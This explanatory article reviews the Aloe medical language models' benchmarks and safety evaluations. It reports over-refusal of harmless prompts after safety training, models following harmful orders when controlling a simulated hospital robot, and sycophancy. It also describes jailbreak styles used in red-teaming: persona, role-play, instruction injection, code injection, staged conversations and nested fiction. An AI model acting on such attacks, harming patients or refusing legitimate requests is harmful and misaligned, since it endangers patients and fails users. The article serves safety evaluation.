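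The other 136 questions require a written answer. Three language models graded each answer as wrong, partly right or right, and the majority decided. GPT-5.2 scored 74.6, while Aloe-Vision 72B scored 49.6, slightly above Qwen2-VL's 45.6. Four medical experts checked the grading on 105 questions and largely agreed with it, though they saw answers from only one model. GPT-5.2 scored 6 points lower on the written questions than on the multiple-choice ones, and Aloe-Vision scored 28 points lower. Although the two formats use different questions, this suggests that Aloe-Vision relies much more on having options to choose from than GPT-5.2 does.

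The group also tested how models handle false information in a prompt. Its HEART benchmark uses medical images with a wrong caption inside the image, a wrong caption in the text, a suggested answer or a mismatched legend. The table gives accuracy on the classification tasks, where guessing would score 41.7 per cent. "Robust" is the version of Aloe-Vision with extra training to resist such misleading prompts.

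| Accuracy (%) | No trick | Caption in image | Caption in text | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 35.6 |
| Aloe-Vision 72B | 63.0 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 75.0 |
| Aloe-Vision 72B, robust | 66.6 | 16.2 | 51.0 | 63.5 |

Models, even GPT-5.2, almost always answer according to a false caption rather than the image. The extra training used 17,200 examples based on a single set of fracture X-rays that is not in HEART, but it also helped with other kinds of image. Its examples covered the same types of trick as the test, so its effect on new types is unknown. The robust model still does much worse than guessing when the caption is inside the image. The standard 72B did better with a suggested answer than without one, possibly because it tends to reject whatever the prompt proposes. The extra training lowered its score with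 a suggested answer.

### Newer models

A medical fine-tune can fall behind quickly. In the same 2026 results, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's successor to Qwen2-VL, beats Aloe-Vision 7B on nine of the ten scores and beats its robust version on seven, without special medical training. At this size, a user would usually gain more from a newer general model than from HPAI's fine-tuning of the old one.

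Hulu-Med is the closest rival among open medical models. Its 32B version is less than half the size of Aloe-Vision 72B but scores higher than it on four of the five established medical image tests. One of the four is SLAKE, whose training data Hulu-Med's developers used and HPAI deliberately left out. Aloe-Vision 72B scores higher on both parts of CareQA-Vision and on pathology images. HPAI did not include Google's MedGemma in this comparison.

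HPAI used MultiMedQA, a pooled set of medical exam questions, in both papers, which allows a rough comparison on text. Aloe Beta 72B scored 77.6 per cent in the earlier study. In the later one, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored 82.0, and no open model scored above 76.4. Aloe Beta 7B looks weaker, with 66.4 against 71.0 for Hulu-Med 7B, which also reads images. The test settings may have differed between the studies, and the later one covered only models that accept images, so it could have left out stronger text models.

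### Outside tests and use

One independent group has published medical results for Aloe. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) studied false medical statements by chatbots. Most of the chatbots were custom medical versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's store, of which they tested 1,500. They also tested ten open medical models, including Aloe Alpha. Each model answered the same clinical question from MedQA five times, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, reliable citations and similar qualities.

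Aloe Alpha scored 0.59, second among the open models to Galactica, a much larger 2022 model that scored 0.65. The open models averaged 0.46 and the custom ChatGPTs 0.92. Aloe also scored lowest of the ten on a measure of how closely an answer's wording resembles the question's, although a good answer does not have to repeat the question.

The ranking is weak evidence because it appears to rest on a single clinical scenario. The custom ChatGPTs may also have had an advantage on citations, since most medical GPTs in the store can search the web. Two other open models, MedAlpaca and Apollo, have identical values on three of the four measures, which suggests a copying error in the results. Ogundoyin and colleagues did not test Meta's Llama 3 assistant, so their study can't show whether HPAI's training improved on it. Alpha is also the oldest Aloe model.

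There is also little evidence of use. The 8B Beta model had 1,261 downloads in the month before late August 2026, according to HPAI's page on Hugging Face. That is a sign of continuing interest, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, and a downloaded model may never be used. HPAI reports no clinical pilot on that page or in its papers on Beta and Aloe-Vision. A hospital could have tried Aloe without HPAI's involvement, but there is no documented case of the models being used in patient care, and HPAI's terms do not allow it.

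## Safety: attack tests and the risk assessment

In HPAI's own attack tests, the two large Aloe Beta models gave unsafe answers about half as often as the official instruct models. The 7B model barely improved on Alibaba's, and the 8B model did worse than Meta's. In an outside test, where language models controlled a simulated hospital robot, the Aloe models broke ethical rules more often than their general-purpose counterparts.

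### Alpha's red teaming

For Aloe Alpha, HPAI collected 1,675 hostile prompts. Some came from a red-teaming set by the AI company Anthropic, some came from an academic collection, and HPAI wrote the rest. Colleagues who did not otherwise work on the model ran the red teaming. The prompts cover seven topics, including weapons, drugs and self-harm, and a dozen attack styles, such as role-play, distracting instructions and orders to adopt a persona with no rules. HPAI kept 477 of the prompts for testing and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe.

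The last stage of alignment, which trained Alpha to refuse such prompts, lowered the attack success rate from 56 to 52 per cent, or about 19 fewer unsafe answers on 477 prompts. The rate fell by 11 points for role-play and by up to 16 for attacks that inject new instructions, but rose by 3 points for two other styles, including a well-known persona jailbreak. Before this stage, jailbreaks almost always worked, while undisguised requests of the same kinds succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. Attacks succeeded most often on the topic of drugs, at 73 per cent before the training and about 69 after it, which is a concern for a medical model.

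The true rates were probably higher. When people at HPAI checked 200 of Alpha's answers, they disagreed with Llama Guard 2's labels on 41, including 38 that they found harmful but the classifier had labeled safe. Correcting the labels would add 17.5 percentage points to the unsafe share of that sample.

HPAI did not run Meta's Llama 3 assistant on these prompts, so the test can't establish whether Alpha is safer than the model it competes with. HPAI did compare the two on five other benchmarks:

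| Benchmark | What it measures | Better score | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Aloe Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Lower | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| Sycophancy | Changing answers to suit the user | Lower | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text in reply to toxic prompts | Lower | 8.2 | 10.7 |
| Hendrycks Ethics | Agreement with human moral judgements | Higher | 67.9 | 73.1 |
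| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | Higher | 51.6 | 56.2 |

HPAI suggests that Alpha lost on the first three because Meta used far more general preference data. Alpha's first alignment stage had only about 11,000 pairs. The results are for the finished model, so they don't show which stage of training caused the losses.

The paper's abstract nevertheless credits Aloe with "a new standard for ethical performance in healthcare LLMs". Of the seven healthcare models in the comparison, Alpha did best on ethics and truthfulness. It was also the most sycophantic, and the second worst on both stereotypes and toxicity. Sycophancy is a particular problem in medicine because the model may agree with a patient who has settled on the wrong diagnosis. On Alpha's model card, HPAI warns that it cannot guarantee the model's safety and that minors should not use it unsupervised.

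### Beta on S-Eval

HPAI tested Beta on S-Eval, an outside benchmark that covers ten attack styles and eight topics, and used a newer classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers. This time it also ran the official instruct models on the same test. Two of the topics include health-related prompts, and the table lists them separately.

| Attack success rate (%) | 7B (Qwen) | 8B (Llama) | 70B (Llama) | 72B (Qwen) |
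|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attack styles: official instruct | 29 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| All attack styles: Aloe Beta | 27 | 22 | 7 | 8 |
| Inappropriate suggestions: official instruct | 35 | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Inappropriate suggestions: Aloe Beta | 28 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| Physical and mental health: official instruct | 20 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Physical and mental health: Aloe Beta | 16 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

Aloe 72B did better than Alibaba's model on all ten attack styles, and Aloe 70B did better than Meta's on nine and tied on the other. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe this as "remarkably high resistance to all attack styles", which goes too far, because attacks that use code injection still succeeded 24 per cent of the time against the 70B and 21 per cent against the 72B. Both models were weakest on inappropriate suggestions, one of the two health-related topics.

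Aloe 8B did worse than Meta's model on eight of the ten styles. Half of the gap comes from one style, in which the attacker uses a staged conversation to draw out an answer. Its success rate rose from 38 to 63 per cent. The 7B's average gain was small, but its results on individual styles changed a lot in both directions, and two styles became about 15 points more successful. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that critical settings need larger models, which are harder for a hospital to run itself.

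The Beta paper's evaluation contains no bias test, although its abstract claims that "On bias and toxicity, the Aloe Beta models significantly improve safety." HPAI did not repeat the stereotype and toxicity benchmarks on which Alpha had done badly. The closest test is S-Eval's hate speech topic, which measures whether a model will write hateful text on request, not whether it gives different advice to different groups of patients.

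The abstract also claims resilience to "unseen jailbreaking attacks". Most of S-Eval's attack styles may well have been new to Aloe, but one, abbreviated DI, is probably DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of fiction and is included in HPAI's training data.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues attribute the gains to cheap alignment methods, meaning DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because an Aloe model also differs from the official one in its medical fine-tuning and merging, and the paper has no S-Eval scores for the merged models before alignment.

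### What DPO does on its own

HPAI isolated the effect of DPO in a separate study, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025), by applying DPO directly to the four official instruct models that it also used as baselines for Beta. The study did not test Aloe itself.

For this study, the group built Egida, a collection of 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets. Wrapping the requests in 20 attack styles produced 61,830 prompts. The group trained the models on some topics and styles and tested them on others, with health among the test topics. To make the training data, the group had each model answer the training prompts and paired that model's unsafe answers with safe ones from two unrelated models. This gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

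Attack success rates on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 10 to 30 points, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. The training would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices. DPO alone can therefore produce gains at least as large as those of Aloe 70B and 72B, which makes HPAI's explanation for those two models plausible.

Aloe 8B was trained on 24,143 red-teaming pairs and still ended up less safe than the Meta model it was merged with. The Egida study makes this result harder to explain, because Llama models responded fastest to safety training there. After 1,000 pairs, Meta's 8B was already safer than Alibaba's 72B. The most likely reason for Aloe's result is that fine-tuning and merging weakened Meta's safety training and DPO did not fully restore it.

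The last stage of Beta's training also made few updates to the model for the number of pairs it used. With 128 pairs in each batch, the 8B model received about 190 updates. The small models in the Egida study trained at the same learning rate in batches of eight, so one pass through 2,000 pairs gave them 250 updates.

#### Needless refusals

A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the Egida study also measured refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Refusals stayed fairly stable for three of the four models. Meta's 70B, the safest of them, began refusing much more after 2,000 pairs, and with nearly 4,000 it refused over 20 per cent of the harmless prompts. Its multiple-choice scores held up, but its written answers overlapped far less with the reference answers.

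Meta's 8B model also deteriorated with larger training sets. At 50,000 pairs it refused up to 35 per cent of the main set and 70 per cent of a harder subset, while Alibaba's 72B model stayed stable even at 100,000. These figures are approximate because software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as apologies, and a model can apologise and then help.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tried mixing general preference data into the safety training. Every mixture gave weaker protection than safety data alone, so they advise against mixing. This may be why HPAI used only red-teaming pairs in Beta's last stage.

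The Beta paper reports no test of needless refusals. Aloe 70B seems the most likely to have this problem, since it is built on Llama and has the lowest attack success rate. The problem is probably not severe, because HPAI trained the model at a tenth of the learning rate used for large models in the Egida study. In Beta's written tests, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found its word-overlap scores within a point of Meta's on seven of nine datasets, which would be unlikely if it were refusing ordinary medical requests. It may still refuse legitimate questions that merely sound dangerous, such as a pharmacist asking what dose of a painkiller is lethal. Nobody has published how often Aloe refuses such questions.

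#### How far to trust the judge

The Egida study checks Llama Guard 3, the classifier that also scored Beta, against human judgement. Five of the authors labelled 1,000 answers from ten models, with three people judging each answer. When cases that people marked as uncertain are left out, the classifier agreed with them 77.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other (75.5 per cent). The two women labelled 37 and 41 per cent of their answers unsafe, and the three men between 29 and 35 per cent, so the labels depend partly on who assigns them.

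Llama Guard 3 is thus about as consistent as a person, but a person would disagree with more than a fifth of its labels. If its mistakes affect Aloe and the official models equally, they make the difference between the models less clear but don't reverse it. The effect may be unequal, however, because HPAI used the same classifier to select safe answers for Egida, and training on those answers could teach a model to write answers that this particular classifier labels safe. People agreed with the classifier less on misinformation, a category close to bad medical advice.

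S-Eval and Egida also count only unsafe answers to hostile requests, so they miss errors such as a wrong dose given in reply to an innocent question. Their prompts are fixed, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after a refusal. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built software that adapts in this way over up to five rounds. They tested it on medical exam questions that models had answered correctly, and it got the models to change to a wrong answer in 94 per cent of cases. That study aimed to cause medical errors rather than to extract dangerous content, so its figure is not comparable with Aloe's. It does suggest that low failure rates on fixed prompts are a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

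### An outside test with a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models by putting each in charge of a simulated robot in a patient room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful orders, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. The orders used no jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether the model's reply and planned actions violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

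On average, the models violated them in 54 per cent of cases. The Aloe models, whether built on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, did so more often than their general-purpose counterparts. Aloe Beta 7B was among the 17 models with violation rates above 80 per cent. Reminding it to behave responsibly lowered its rate by 11.5 points, one of the largest improvements, but none of the 17 fell below 71.9 per cent.

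Medical training does not always have this effect. The medical model was safer in seven of 14 pairs of medical and general models, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models, also fine-tuned from Llama, were consistently safer than their general counterparts.

These results seem at odds with the S-Eval scores, at least for the 7B, which did slightly better than Alibaba's model on that test. Aloe may have learned to refuse requests in conversation but not when planning actions. HPAI also trained Beta on about 70,000 examples of calling software tools, which could make it more likely to carry out commands. Nobody has tested either explanation. Because HPAI's terms rule out clinical use, the study is more useful as evidence that Aloe's safety training may not extend to new settings than as a forecast of what Aloe would do in a hospital.

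Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every order into a harmless version to check for needless refusals. Only one of the 72 models, a small Llama model from Meta, refused more than half of these. No Aloe model therefore refused more than half of the harmless orders in this test, though some may have refused a smaller share.

### The risk assessment

HPAI published a written risk assessment with Alpha. It took the method from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 about the social effects of openly released models. The method centres on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. HPAI identified three risks specific to healthcare and took each through six steps. For the impersonation of doctors, they run as follows:

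1. Threat: Someone uses Aloe to write plausible medical text, hides its origin and poses as a doctor, either for money or to influence a particular person's care. They would need some initial credibility, such as a fake clinic website, and hardware fast enough for live chat. To deceive a specific patient, they would also need to know the patient's history.
2. Existing risk: Impostors already practise medicine around the world, endangering patients and making millions of dollars. (HPAI's summary of the same risk puts the profit in billions.)
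3. Existing defences: Medical associations certify doctors, and the public learns to rely on certified ones.
4. Marginal risk: A healthcare model makes impersonation easier wherever doctor and patient do not meet in person.
5. New defences: Public education about the unreliability of digital content, face-to-face appointments for important decisions, and laws requiring labels on AI-generated content.
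6. Uncertainty: The analysis assumes that the danger is confined to digital communication and limited by the model's speed. Faster models, or ones connected to speech software, could spread it further.

The risk assessment in the Beta paper is nearly the same as Alpha's, though Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe it as "entirely reproduced." They extended the fifth step for each risk. For impersonation, they added checks that a human is on the other end of the line, and watermarks that identify AI-generated text.

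The fourth step is weaker than the method allows because HPAI compares Aloe only with websites, books and human impostors. An impostor can also download the official Llama or Qwen assistant. Aloe's exam scores are at most a few points higher than theirs, so it probably adds little to this risk. HPAI also assesses all four Beta models as one, but a comparison with the official assistants would have shown that the 8B Aloe model is easier to jailbreak than Meta's version, while the 70B is harder.

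#### Medical decisions without a doctor

The second risk is that people diagnose or treat themselves based on a model's advice. HPAI notes that many already do so with information from the internet. A model adds to the danger because its fluent answers seem more reliable than they are and its personalized advice is easier to act on. HPAI says sycophancy increases the risk further, and Alpha scored worse on sycophancy than Meta's model.

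The proposed defences are public education and training models to attach warnings to medical answers. The Beta version also proposes strong guardrails and a second model to detect requests likely to lead to self-medication. HPAI does not describe a training stage for these warnings, and it leaves others to build the detector.

The analysis assumes that a doctor is available. HPAI acknowledges that for many people the alternative to a model may be no medical advice at all, and says that the risk "needs to be reassessed" for them. This concession is fair but large, because HPAI has said an open medical model could help most in places with few experts. The assessment does not establish whether Aloe would do more good than harm there.

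HPAI's risk assessment also leaves out errors that occur under supervision. A doctor could harm a patient by trusting a confidently worded but wrong summary, even if no one misuses the model. The assessment does not consider whether Aloe's mistakes affect some groups of patients more than others.

#### Dangerous substances and procedures

The third risk is that someone uses a model to learn about dangerous drugs or procedures. The information is already public, but a model can gather it and explain it more simply. HPAI assumes that the ingredients would still be much harder to get than the instructions.

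Alignment training is the main defence, but HPAI concedes that it is insufficient because jailbreaks still overcome it. The group first wrote this about Alpha, which gave unsafe answers to about half of its test attacks, and repeated it for Beta without adding the new results. Jailbreaks still work on every Beta model, though much less often on the large ones.

The Beta version also proposes auxiliary models that block dangerous requests. These could protect a service that HPAI or a hospital runs, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out the blocker or retrain the model. Nakao and Takemoto cite research in which fine-tuning weakened safety training even when the new data was harmless. For extreme cases, HPAI suggests putting highly sensitive material into separate models that only licensed users can access. This is the only one of its proposals that controls who holds the weights,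 and it would mean giving up open release for those models.
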